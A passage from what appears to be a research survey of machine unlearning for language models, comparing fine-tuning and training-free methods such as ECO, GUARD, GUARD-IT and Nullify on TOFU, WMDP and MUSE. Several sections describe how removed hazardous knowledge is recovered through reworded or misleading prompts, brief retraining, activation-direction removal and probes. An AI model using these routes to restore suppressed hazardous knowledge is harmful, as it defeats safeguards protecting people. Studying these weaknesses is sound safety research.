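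UNDIAL avoids the collapse, but like the other methods, it loses utility when it forgets strongly. A fall from 0.72 to 0.45 is still a substantial loss, and perplexity rose from 17 to 66. On Llama-2-7B, too, larger values of $\gamma$ moved the model further from the reference on the retain set with little further forgetting. Applying the loss only to nouns and names, on the theory that these carry the facts, improved the trade-off on GPT-Neo. The choice of target is also a weakness, because the model can learn to state the same fact in slightly different words if the runner-up is a synonym of the memorised word.

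### What researchers still compare against

Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares its new method with NPO and RMU on WMDP. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, WGA and three newer methods, but not plain gradient ascent or UNDIAL. Gradient ascent is now used mainly as a component of the other methods and as an example of what to avoid.

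Yang and colleagues' results are useful because they separate two things that TOFU's own scores run together. One score combines statistical measures of forgetting and retention. For the other, a language model acts as judge and rates the answers to forget-set questions for fluency, relevance and correctness. On the 10% split with Llama-3.2-3B, higher is better in both columns:

| Method | Forgetting and retention | Quality of answers about the forget set |
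|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Gradient difference | 5.6 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| SimNPO | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| WGA | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| LUNAR | 7.4 | 7.4 |

WGA forgets the answers and keeps the rest, which gives it the best statistical score in the table. But its text is almost the worst, and what it writes about deleted authors is close to gibberish. LUNAR, a newer method that steers the model towards refusals, scores well on both measures. The pattern varies with the model, and on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, WGA's text was nearly as good as the original model's. Tuning can also change the ranking. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* that careful tuning could bring variants of gradient ascent level with much newer methods, or ahead of them.

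## How training-free methods withhold knowledge

Many training-free methods rely on a gate to recognise queries about the forget set. If the gate is reliable, utility is easy to protect, because every other query goes to the original model. However, it is hard to define which queries are about the forget set. Some methods have no gate and intervene on every query, which is simpler but puts utility at risk.

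### Changing the prompt

Through in-context learning, language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) used this in *In-Context Unlearning* to make models forget individual training examples. They fine-tuned models to label short texts, for example to mark film reviews as positive or negative. To unlearn one review, the developer starts the prompt with that review and a wrong label, adds a few other training examples with their correct labels, and ends with the user's query.

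The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about that review, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on it. The correct examples keep it from falling too far. With only two correct examples, an attack that tries to tell unlearned reviews from unseen ones scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.58 before unlearning, so the method had made the unlearned reviews easier to identify. Four or six correct examples worked best. Keeping the right label on the review, or mislabelling a different review, worked less well, so the effect depends on both that review and its wrong label.

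This method needs no access to the weights, so a company that only rents a model can use it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest it as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model. However, the prompt grows with every deletion, which makes each query slower and rules out large requests. The method can also reduce accuracy. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, ten deletions lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%. The share of deleted examples that the attack could identify fell from 2.5% to 1.4%, where guessing would give 1%. The model leaked very little even before the deletions, so it lost a lot of accuracy for a small gain in privacy.

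*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method's tests measure classification rather than knowledge, and that producing wrong outputs is not forgetting. The first objection is fair, because a model that becomes less sure whether a review is positive has not lost a fact, and even SQuAD gives the model the passage that contains the answer. The second is weaker, because the method aims to lower the model's confidence to that of the retrained reference, which also gets some labels wrong.

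A simpler approach is to tell the model to act as if it had never heard of the subject. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put such an instruction before 300 questions about Harry Potter and had GPT-4 rate how familiar with the books each answer seemed. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score. It worked better on larger Llama-2 models and best on GPT-4, presumably because stronger models follow instructions more closely.

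The instruction also affected questions unrelated to Harry Potter. Llama-2-7B's accuracy barely changed on two general tests and fell from 74% to 64% on a third. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four choices per question, it fell from 58% to 19%. Guessing would score about 25%, which suggests that the extra text disrupted how the model handled the questions rather than removing its common sense. On TOFU, a similar instruction did not change the model's answers about the invented authors.

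### Corrupting the prompt

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents ECO, a system that doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions. A small language model, trained to separate the forget set from the retain set, first scores every prompt. If the score passes a threshold, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the main model. Changing one number in each token's list was enough. The main model then has to answer a slightly garbled version of the question.

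Once the classifier has flagged a prompt, the system could simply return a refusal. Liu and colleagues reject this because a retrained model would almost never reply with a stock refusal. They instead look for the noise strength $\sigma$ at which the model performs about as well as the retrained reference would. If $m_i(\sigma)$ is the model's score on measure $i$ and $v_i$ is the estimated score of the reference, they minimise the average gap over $K$ measures:

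$$d(\sigma) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|m_i(\sigma) - v_i\right|.$$

Computing gradients through a very large model takes a lot of memory. ECO avoids this by trying slightly stronger and slightly weaker noise, estimating the slope from the two results, and moving $\sigma$ downhill:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}.$$

As an illustration, suppose the target is 25% accuracy on four-choice questions and the current strength is 10. With $\mu = 1$, the model scores 45% at strength 11 and 55% at strength 9, so the gaps from the target are 0.20 and 0.30 and the estimated slope is $-0.05$. With a step size $\eta$ of 40, the strength rises to 12. For hazardous knowledge, Liu and colleagues tuned the strength once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions and answers written by GPT-4, then reused it on models of up to 236 billion parameters.

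The target is a guess, because nobody has a version of the model retrained without the hazardous texts. A target of 25% assumes that such a model would know nothing relevant, although it could probably work out some answers from ordinary biology.

ECO also depends heavily on its classifier. On TOFU, the classifier never flagged a question it should have let through, so utility did not change. But Liu and colleagues trained it on the entire forget set, so its training data included the questions it had to catch. They argue that this is legitimate because the forget set fully defines what the model should forget. Their tests on hazardous knowledge are more demanding because they trained the classifier on synthetic questions and held out the real ones. The classifier also covers only part of a very long prompt, so it can miss a relevant question in the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest checking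 long prompts in segments.

### Filtering the answer

A gate can also come after the model has answered. Thaker and colleagues checked each answer from a TOFU model and withheld it if it concerned a deleted author. They tried four filters, with these results on the 10% split:

| Filter | Deleted authors: answers withheld | Retained authors: questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to look for the authors | 92.2% | 99.5% |
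| Llama-2-7B, prompted the same way | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 93% |
| Search for the authors' names | 92% | 100% |

The plain name search did about as well as GPT-4, though it presumably missed answers that refer to the author only as "he" or "she". Llama-2-7B without extra training blocked most of the answers it should have let through. TOFU is an easy case for filters because every question is about one person from a known list, whereas no comparable list of names exists for dangerous virology.

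A filter withholds the text but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it can't pass TOFU's forget-quality test. Thaker and colleagues accept this but reply that people who use a model through a company's interface never have the retrained model to compare it with, and that a filter may serve them well enough. That is reasonable if the aim is only to keep the answer from those users. But if the system refuses questions only about certain people, a user can work out who asked for deletion.

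### Restricting words during generation

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the model generates its answer. A small classifier uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to predict whether the prompt concerns the forget set. If it does, GUARD finds the forget-set answer closest in meaning to the prompt and extracts the phrases that the model must not produce. The researchers used ChatGPT-4o-mini for this extraction, though Llama-2-7B did about as well.

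The model then writes its answer by beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends each of them one token at a time. GUARD gives every possible extension a cost:

$$C = -\log p(\text{next token}) + P_{\text{match}} + P_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The first penalty, $P_{\text{match}}$, is infinite if the end of the text matches any part of a forbidden phrase, which eliminates the candidate. The second, $P_{\text{meaning}}$, depends on how close the latest word is in meaning to a forbidden phrase. GUARD measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This penalty grows in proportion to the similarity below 0.5 and is infinite, again eliminating the candidate, at 0.5 or more.

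Suppose a model is asked for Carmen Montenegro's genre, which is historical fiction, and gives "historical" a probability of 0.90 and "romance" 0.04. GUARD eliminates "historical" because it begins a forbidden phrase. "Romance" gets a score of $-\log 0.04$, or about 3.2, plus a small penalty based on its meaning, and GUARD chooses it if no remaining option scores lower. The model then writes a fluent wrong answer, much as a retrained model would.

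The choice of what to forbid has a large effect on the text. When Deng and colleagues forbade selected phrases, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones was 0.39, close to the retrained reference's 0.41. The overlap fell to 0.02 when they forbade every word of the true answer. Forget quality was 0.16 in both cases, so it did not reflect this difference.

They also tested each penalty by removing it. Forget quality fell from 0.16 to 0.003 without the meaning penalty and to 0.05 without the exact match. The second drop is weak evidence, because on the 40 questions of TOFU's 1% split it corresponds to the largest gap rising from 0.25 to about 0.30, a difference of two questions. The meaning penalty seems to account for most of the effect, but it compares only one word at a time, so a description that conveys the fact through several harmless words may get through.

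### Steering through a gate

Activation steering changes the model's internal activations as it processes a prompt, before it produces an output. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* introduced one such method in 2026, GUARD-IT, which is unrelated to GUARD despite the name. GUARD-IT prepares steering vectors in advance and applies them only to queries that resemble the forget set.

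GUARD-IT first uses a small, ready-made sentence encoder to turn each forget document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar topics. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the documents by topic, choosing the number of groups that separates them best. Next, GUARD-IT runs the documents through the language model and averages each group's activations at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the model, to get one vector per group. A single vector for the whole forget set would work less well because the directions for unlike topics partly cancel when averaged. GUARD-IT also computes one average, $r$, for the retain set. This preparation requires no training and took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

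When a query arrives, the same encoder processes it, and the gate compares the result with the centre of each group. If no group reaches a cosine similarity of 0.55, the model runs unmodified. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the vectors of the groups that do, giving $p$, and removes the part of $p$ that lies along the retain average:

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

If $r$ is $(1,0)$ and $p$ is $(3,4)$, then $v$ is $(0,4)$. This removes the part that the forget documents share with everything else and leaves only the part specific to them. In tests, removing the shared part made almost no difference to forgetting or utility. It mainly helped the text stay fluent under strong steering.

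GUARD-IT next rescales $v$ to the typical length of an activation, giving $\hat v$. It subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of this from the current activation $h$ and restores the original length:

$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h - \alpha\hat v}{\|h - \alpha\hat v\|}.$$

Suppose $h$ is also $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and that 5 is the typical length, so $\hat v = (0,5)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the subtraction gives $(3,3)$, which has length 4.24. Stretching it back to length 5 gives about $(3.54, 3.54)$. The activation has turned by about 8 degrees without getting shorter. Keeping the length matters because later layers are sensitive to it, and changing it can garble the text.

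GUARD-IT compared steering with refusal by keeping the gate and replacing the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On the 1% split with Llama-3.2-1B, the answers' overlap with the true ones was still 0.80 with the instruction, compared with 0.50 under steering. As in Thaker and colleagues' experiment, a model fine-tuned on TOFU largely failed to follow the instruction in its prompt.

#### How well the gate works

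Steering without the gate seriously reduces a model's utility. When the designers applied one vector to every query, utility fell from 0.60 to zero for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.67 to between 0.52 and 0.54 for the 3B model. This experiment also removed the clustering, so the missing gate may not account for all of the loss.

The designers set the threshold of 0.55 by comparing the forget set with 5,000 passages of ordinary web text, nearly all of which scored well below it. Questions about retained TOFU authors were closer to the forget set, with a typical similarity of about 0.42, and some exceeded the threshold because all the authors come from the same invented world. Simple keyword matching worked as well as the sentence encoder, which suggests that the gate mostly detects topics. Topic detection may be enough to tell a novel from general web text, but it is less useful for telling dangerous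 biology from closely related harmless biology.

On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.2-1B, the gate fired on 86% of the forget questions. The other 14%, about 28 of the 200, reached the unmodified model, which can still answer them. The designers then put seven kinds of misleading framing around the unchanged questions, and the gate fired on 74% of them. It fired on only 1% of unrelated inputs. Under the misleading framing, the answers' average overlap with the true ones was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the gate was off.

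Rewording the questions made no measurable difference, but rewording the forget documents before computing the vectors weakened the steering. The vectors therefore depend partly on the documents' original wording, even though the gate doesn't. A developer who no longer has the exact documents would get a weaker result.

A query that triggers the gate can still get the true answer. One TOFU question is about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. After steering, the 1B model wrote that the parents' work had shaped the author's worldview, without naming an occupation. The 3B model described the mother as a florist and the father as a chef. The 8B model gave both occupations correctly.

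Steering also leaves evidence that the model was trained on the forget set. Before unlearning, membership inference attacks separated forget-set examples from unseen ones almost perfectly, with scores near 1.00. With steering, four of the five attacks scored about 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from chance, because steering makes forget-set text look less familiar than text the model never saw. An attacker who knows this can reverse the guesses and score about 0.75.

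### Steering without a gate

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, try to do without a separate gate. They apply the same matrix $M$ to every query and design it so that the result is close to zero for retained queries. If $h_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model has taken in the whole question, the activation $h_t$ at each position $t$ of the prompt changes as follows:

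$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,M h_{\text{last}}.$$

Nullify alters the model's activations at ten layers while the model processes the prompt. The model then generates its answer from the altered activations, so the method doesn't have to intervene again at each new word.

The matrix is a product of two parts, $M = \Delta P$. The projector $P$ handles retention. Zhai and colleagues run the retained prompts through the model, find the directions in which their activations are strong, and build $P$ to remove those directions from whatever it receives. Suppose there are only two dimensions and all retained activations lie along $(1,0)$. The projector is then

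$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns a forget query's activation of $(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$. It turns a retained activation of $(1,0)$ into $(0,0)$, and since $\Delta$ can only produce zero from that, the retained query gets no correction.

The other part, $\Delta$, handles forgetting. Its target, $g$, is the difference between two average activations. One comes from forget questions followed by their true answers, and the other from the same questions followed by "I don't know". The direction therefore points from admitting ignorance towards giving the memorised answer, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model the opposite way. Writing $H$ for the matrix whose columns are the activations of the forget queries, and $G$ for a matrix with a copy of $g$ in each column, Zhai and colleagues choose $\Delta$ to minimise

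$$\|\Delta P H - G\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta P\|^2.$$

The first term is an ordinary least-squares fit, and the second keeps the matrix small. The problem has an exact solution, so solving it requires no training run.

In the example, with $(3,4)$ as the only forget query, the solution gives

$$M\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix} = \frac{16}{16+\lambda}\,g.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the value Zhai and colleagues use, this is about $0.62g$. Their usual $\alpha$ is $-2$, so the correction is $-1.23g$. If $g$ is $(2,1)$, the activation moves from $(3,4)$ to about $(0.54, 2.77)$.

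In Nullify's formula, the projector acts on the incoming activation. Since every forget query has the same target, $M$ can only produce a multiple of $g$, which can point in any direction. In the example, $g$ has a component of 2 along the retained direction. The formula therefore differs slightly from Zhai and colleagues' description, in which the projector confines each correction to directions that retained activations don't use. In effect, Nullify does have a gradual gate, because it gives each query a score and adds $g$ in proportion to that score.

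The method can therefore disturb a retained query that the sample doesn't represent. Suppose a harmless question has the activation $(1,2)$. The projector turns this into $(0,2)$, so the question receives half the correction that the forget query received. GUARD-IT would leave the question unchanged if it fell below the threshold.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and retained queries use most of them to some extent. Nullify's projector removes only the strongest quarter of these dimensions, so some correction remains even for the sampled queries. On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the correct answer about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.86, although the text of the answers hardly changed. On the 10% split with Qwen3-8B, the text's overlap with the correct answers also fell, from 0.999 to 0.801. The projector's sample included the retain split,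 so these losses occurred on material the method was meant to protect.

The projector is still essential. Without it, Llama-2-7B's utility was only 0.36 at the mildest steering strength tested, and fell to 0.01 with stronger steering. The "I don't know" direction seems to matter less. When Zhai and colleagues replaced it with a random direction of the same length, forget quality fell from 0.97 to 0.47, which still passes the test easily. Much of the measured forgetting may come from moving the activation away from its usual position, whatever the direction, much as it does in RMU.

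Nullify is sensitive to $\lambda$. On the 5% split, forget quality was close to zero when $\lambda$ was 0.5 or less, rose to 0.97 at $\lambda = 10$, and fell to 0.14 at $\lambda = 300$. For each $\lambda$, Zhai and colleagues reported results at the steering strength that gave the best forget quality. A developer couldn't choose the strength that way, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained reference model.

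Rewording gives a mixed picture. Zhai and colleagues counted how often an answer about a deleted author contained the exact true answer:

| Questions | Original model | Retrained reference | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Paraphrased | 47.8% | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| Six kinds of indirect prompt, averaged | 39.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The match in the last row is partly a coincidence. For one kind of prompt, Nullify leaked the answer 22% of the time and the reference 9%, while for another the figures were 1% and 7%. A quarter of the plain questions still produced the true answer. All of these prompts followed fixed templates, so the results don't show how well the method would withhold answers from someone who adapts their prompts to its replies.

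### What the system has to keep

A developer can discard the forget set after fine-tuning, but training-free methods usually have to keep something derived from it for as long as the model is in use. In-context unlearning puts the deleted examples themselves into the prompt, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs. GUARD looks up the original answers from the forget set whenever its classifier flags a query. A filter that searches for names needs a list of the people who asked to be forgotten.

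Steering methods store less readable material, but GUARD-IT's vectors are averages of activations on the forget documents, and according to its paper, the stored vectors need their own protection. Nullify's matrix is also derived from the forget questions and answers. None of these papers measures how much of the original text someone could recover from such vectors or matrices. This is awkward for a privacy request, because the company has to keep a trace of the data to stop the model from revealing it.

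Because GUARD-IT keeps its vectors in a separate store, a developer who finds that it has suppressed the wrong thing can inspect, adjust or delete the vectors for that request. Deleting them restores the original behaviour, but anyone else who can remove the store can do the same.

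## The case for changing the weights, and whether the knowledge is gone

The main argument for fine-tuning is that anyone who controls a training-free system can switch its unlearning off. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) argue in *DUET* that fine-tuned unlearning is more robust because nobody can undo it by removing an instruction. They accept that fine-tuning needs more data and computation and puts utility at greater risk.

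The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Prompts, filters and gates are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so everyone who downloads the model gets the change.

A fine-tuned model also runs at the same speed as before, whereas gates, searches and longer prompts slow a system down. The developer of a fine-tuned model doesn't have to store anything derived from the forget set.

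The remaining reason for changing the weights is convenience. Shankar and colleagues attribute the dominance of gradient-based methods partly to their fit with existing training pipelines. A company that trains language models already has the code and hardware, so unlearning is one more training run with a different loss. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies only fine-tuning because it is widely adopted. Convenience helps explain why fine-tuning is popular, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

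### Three kinds of access

How well unlearning works depends on whether people can only ask the model ordinary questions, can write prompts designed to get around the unlearning, or have the weights and can retrain them.

| Access | Training-free methods | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Usually work if the gate recognises the query | Usually works for the kinds of question used in training |
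| Control of the prompt | Fail if the prompt gets past the gate or overrides the instruction | Unusual prompts can recover part of the knowledge |
| Possession of the weights | No protection | Some protection, but brief retraining often restores the knowledge |

Even ordinary queries can reveal more than a benchmark measures, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives the forgotten answer 2% of the time, someone who asks 64 times has a 73% chance of seeing it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured leakage over 64 sampled answers on TOFU. The original model scored 84.3. NPO lowered this only to 75.9, and RMU raised it to 96.7. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained without the forgotten data, which would also guess some answers correctly in 64 attempts.

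Someone who controls the prompt can recover more of the unlearned knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) made Llama-3-8B unlearn biology, then reworded the questions, translated them, or preceded them with a few answered questions on another subject. Gradient ascent with a KL term had cut the model's accuracy from 69.6% to 11.7%, and the most effective prompt raised it to 39.6%. After RMU, the most effective prompt raised accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%.

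Their headline increase of 1,750% is a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, still below the 25% expected from guessing. It matters more that the model rarely gave a usable answer before the prompt changed. When it did, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model. The unlearning had mostly stopped it from answering in the required form.

Training-free methods are vulnerable to prompts in a different way. Misleading framing can get a question past the gate, as it sometimes did with GUARD-IT, and a user may be able to override an instruction in the prompt.

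Training-free methods offer no protection once someone has the weights. Fine-tuning offers some, but Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers restored an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions without changing its weights. They removed certain directions from the model's activations, and accuracy returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. In related tests, the whole effect of unlearning depended on 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights.

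Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, and this training may reverse fine-tuned unlearning. A training-free system may do better if the company keeps the system's gate in front of the customised model. GUARD-IT's gate uses a separate sentence encoder, which the customer's training wouldn't alter, although the steering vectors might work less well on the customised model.

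Shankar and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to the threat. They think suppressing the output is enough to stop ordinary users from extracting copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, they ask that the unlearned model be equivalent to the retrained reference, and they conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves this.

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

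In the usual relearning test, researchers retrain a model on the forgotten facts and then question it about them. Correct answers don't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may have learned the facts afresh. Comparing how quickly it learns them with how quickly a reference model trained without them does can settle this, but no such reference exists for knowledge acquired in pretraining.

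Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by testing different facts from the ones they retrain on. They start with a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

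where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model had truly forgotten this, its weights would give no clue to whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't teach the held-out facts, so if the model answers questions about them well, the information was still in its weights.

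The main experiments used Llama 3 (8B) and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could pass only if the model had forgotten the fact itself and not just one way of phrasing it.

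They retrained the original model in the same way and calculated a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate is somewhat higher than the share of knowledge that survived, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model gets 60% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of 53%, while a model that knew nothing would get 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. Even after allowing for guessing, most of the knowledge was still there.

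When Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge about dates that RMU was meant to remove. The need to protect utility therefore can't fully explain why so much of the knowledge survived.

The results were different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained the model on them before unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35%, close to chance, for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything the test could detect.

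Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but the result supports the concern that success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method can remove a phone number or a virology fact learned in pretraining.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. This left the facts in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

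The test shows more reliably that unlearning failed than that it worked. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a broad skill such as programming.

### Harmless text can bring the facts back

The retraining data doesn't even have to concern the forgotten subject. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web text. These are their results on WMDP's biology questions:

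| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent with KL | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent with KL | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

They trained for 1,000 steps, but 100 steps on their general biology dataset were usually enough to undo the unlearning. That small amount of general text could hardly have taught the models specialist biology. A company could therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning when it updates a model for another purpose.

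Researchers had tended to think that this "benign relearning" worked best when the new text covered a related topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier benchmark supporting this view had compared related and unrelated collections of different sizes, so the models received different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each collection for the same number of steps and took the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even Latin filler text worked about as well.

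They then tested whether the form of a sentence matters more than its topic. They made a Llama-2-7B chat model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining it separately on two sets of questions. One set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions.

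The similarly worded questions consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, although some contained the forgotten names. The similarly worded questions contained none of the names but restored them within a few steps.

A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is" and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning made the stock phrase much less likely but affected the name less. Retraining on other authors brings back the phrase, and the model can then produce the name. This explains the recovery well for TOFU, where many questions share a pattern, but it may matter less for varied text from pretraining.

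Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the training can no longer succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. With this change, names did not return after 50 steps of gradient ascent, and the model kept more of its knowledge about retained authors. The remedy takes little work, but it has been shown to work only against retraining with similarly worded questions, a narrower test than Deeb and Roger's.

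### What fine-tuning leaves inside the model

A reference model retrained without the forget set would respond to questions about it as it does to any other question about unfamiliar material. To test whether unlearned models do the same, Ren and colleagues divided TOFU into a forget set, a retain set and a set the model had never seen, then unlearned the forget set with gradient difference or NPO. Before unlearning, the model's activations for the three sets looked alike. Afterwards, its activations for the forget set were far from those for the other two, so the model could distinguish the deleted material from unfamiliar material.

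They also joined an ordinary question to a forgotten one, for example by asking where the Eiffel Tower is and then who wrote an invented book. The models had answered the ordinary questions correctly when these were asked alone, but did worse on them when a forgotten question followed. The activations for the combined prompt moved towards the region that the forget set occupied. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise the target data, which acts as a signal to suppress the answer.

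Fine-tuning had built something like a gate into the weights. This weakens the contrast between the two families, since gradient ascent is supposed to reverse learning and a training-free gate only blocks the results of learning. The evidence for the signal is fairly strong because the combined questions test its effect directly. Ren and colleagues also report more forgetting when the activations were further apart, but they compared only two methods on two models.

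Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the suppression in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in the model's activations. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation $h$ by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with it:

$$A = h\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h}.$$

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means it opposes it. Removing knowledge should reduce the positive influences, but Yang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly increased the negative ones. If one neuron adds 5 to an answer's score, unlearning could reduce that 5 to zero, or it could leave the neuron alone and make a second neuron subtract 5. The output is the same either way, but in the latter case anything that disrupts the second neuron brings the answer back.

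They then retrained the models on a tenth or three-tenths of the forget set and tested them on the remaining facts, which were about well-known people. Llama-3.2-3B originally scored 92%, and all the methods had cut its accuracy to 0%. After retraining on three-tenths of the facts, accuracy was 75.5% for RMU, 73.3% for gradient ascent and 18.8% for NPO. Unlike Deeb and Roger, they did not choose facts that were independent of one another, so the retraining may have helped the model guess some answers.

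Training on 1,000 harmless instructions had a smaller effect. With Llama, accuracy rose to between 14% and 33%, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning at a threshold of 33%, apparently the level of random choice, so these results may show only that the model had gone back to answering at random. With Qwen-2.5-3B, however, accuracy after unlearning by gradient ascent rose to 63.6%.

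Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty when unlearning strengthens the negative influences, which pushes training to weaken the positive ones instead. On Llama it scored between 13% and 15% after every kind of retraining. On Qwen it scored 4.8% after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, but 29.4% after retraining on three-tenths. It was the most robust method in both comparisons, although its lead over NPO on Llama was small.

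#### Hidden answers

A model's last layer turns its final activation $R$ into a logit for each token by computing $WR + b$. Reisizadeh and colleagues use this step to show how a model could still contain an answer that doesn't appear in its output. If there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

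Now suppose that the activation stores a forgotten answer along some direction $v$. If moving along $v$ changes every logit by the same amount, the output doesn't reveal the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how far a direction departs from this ideal by

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\|Wv - \lambda\mathbf{1}\|_\infty,$$

which is zero when the change to every logit is identical. Let $S$ be the forgotten answer, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Under certain assumptions about the noise in the activations, they prove that

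$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each possible answer, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $N$ measures how widely the positions are spread (for a normal distribution, it equals the variance). If $\varepsilon = 0$, $N = 3$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the output contains no information about the answer, but the activation contains at least one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

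The proof shows only that a model could hide knowledge this way. To find out whether real models keep hidden answers, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders, called probes, to read answers from the activations at each layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. The correct answer to one question from MUSE's news articles was 2005. After NPO the model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end produced 2005.

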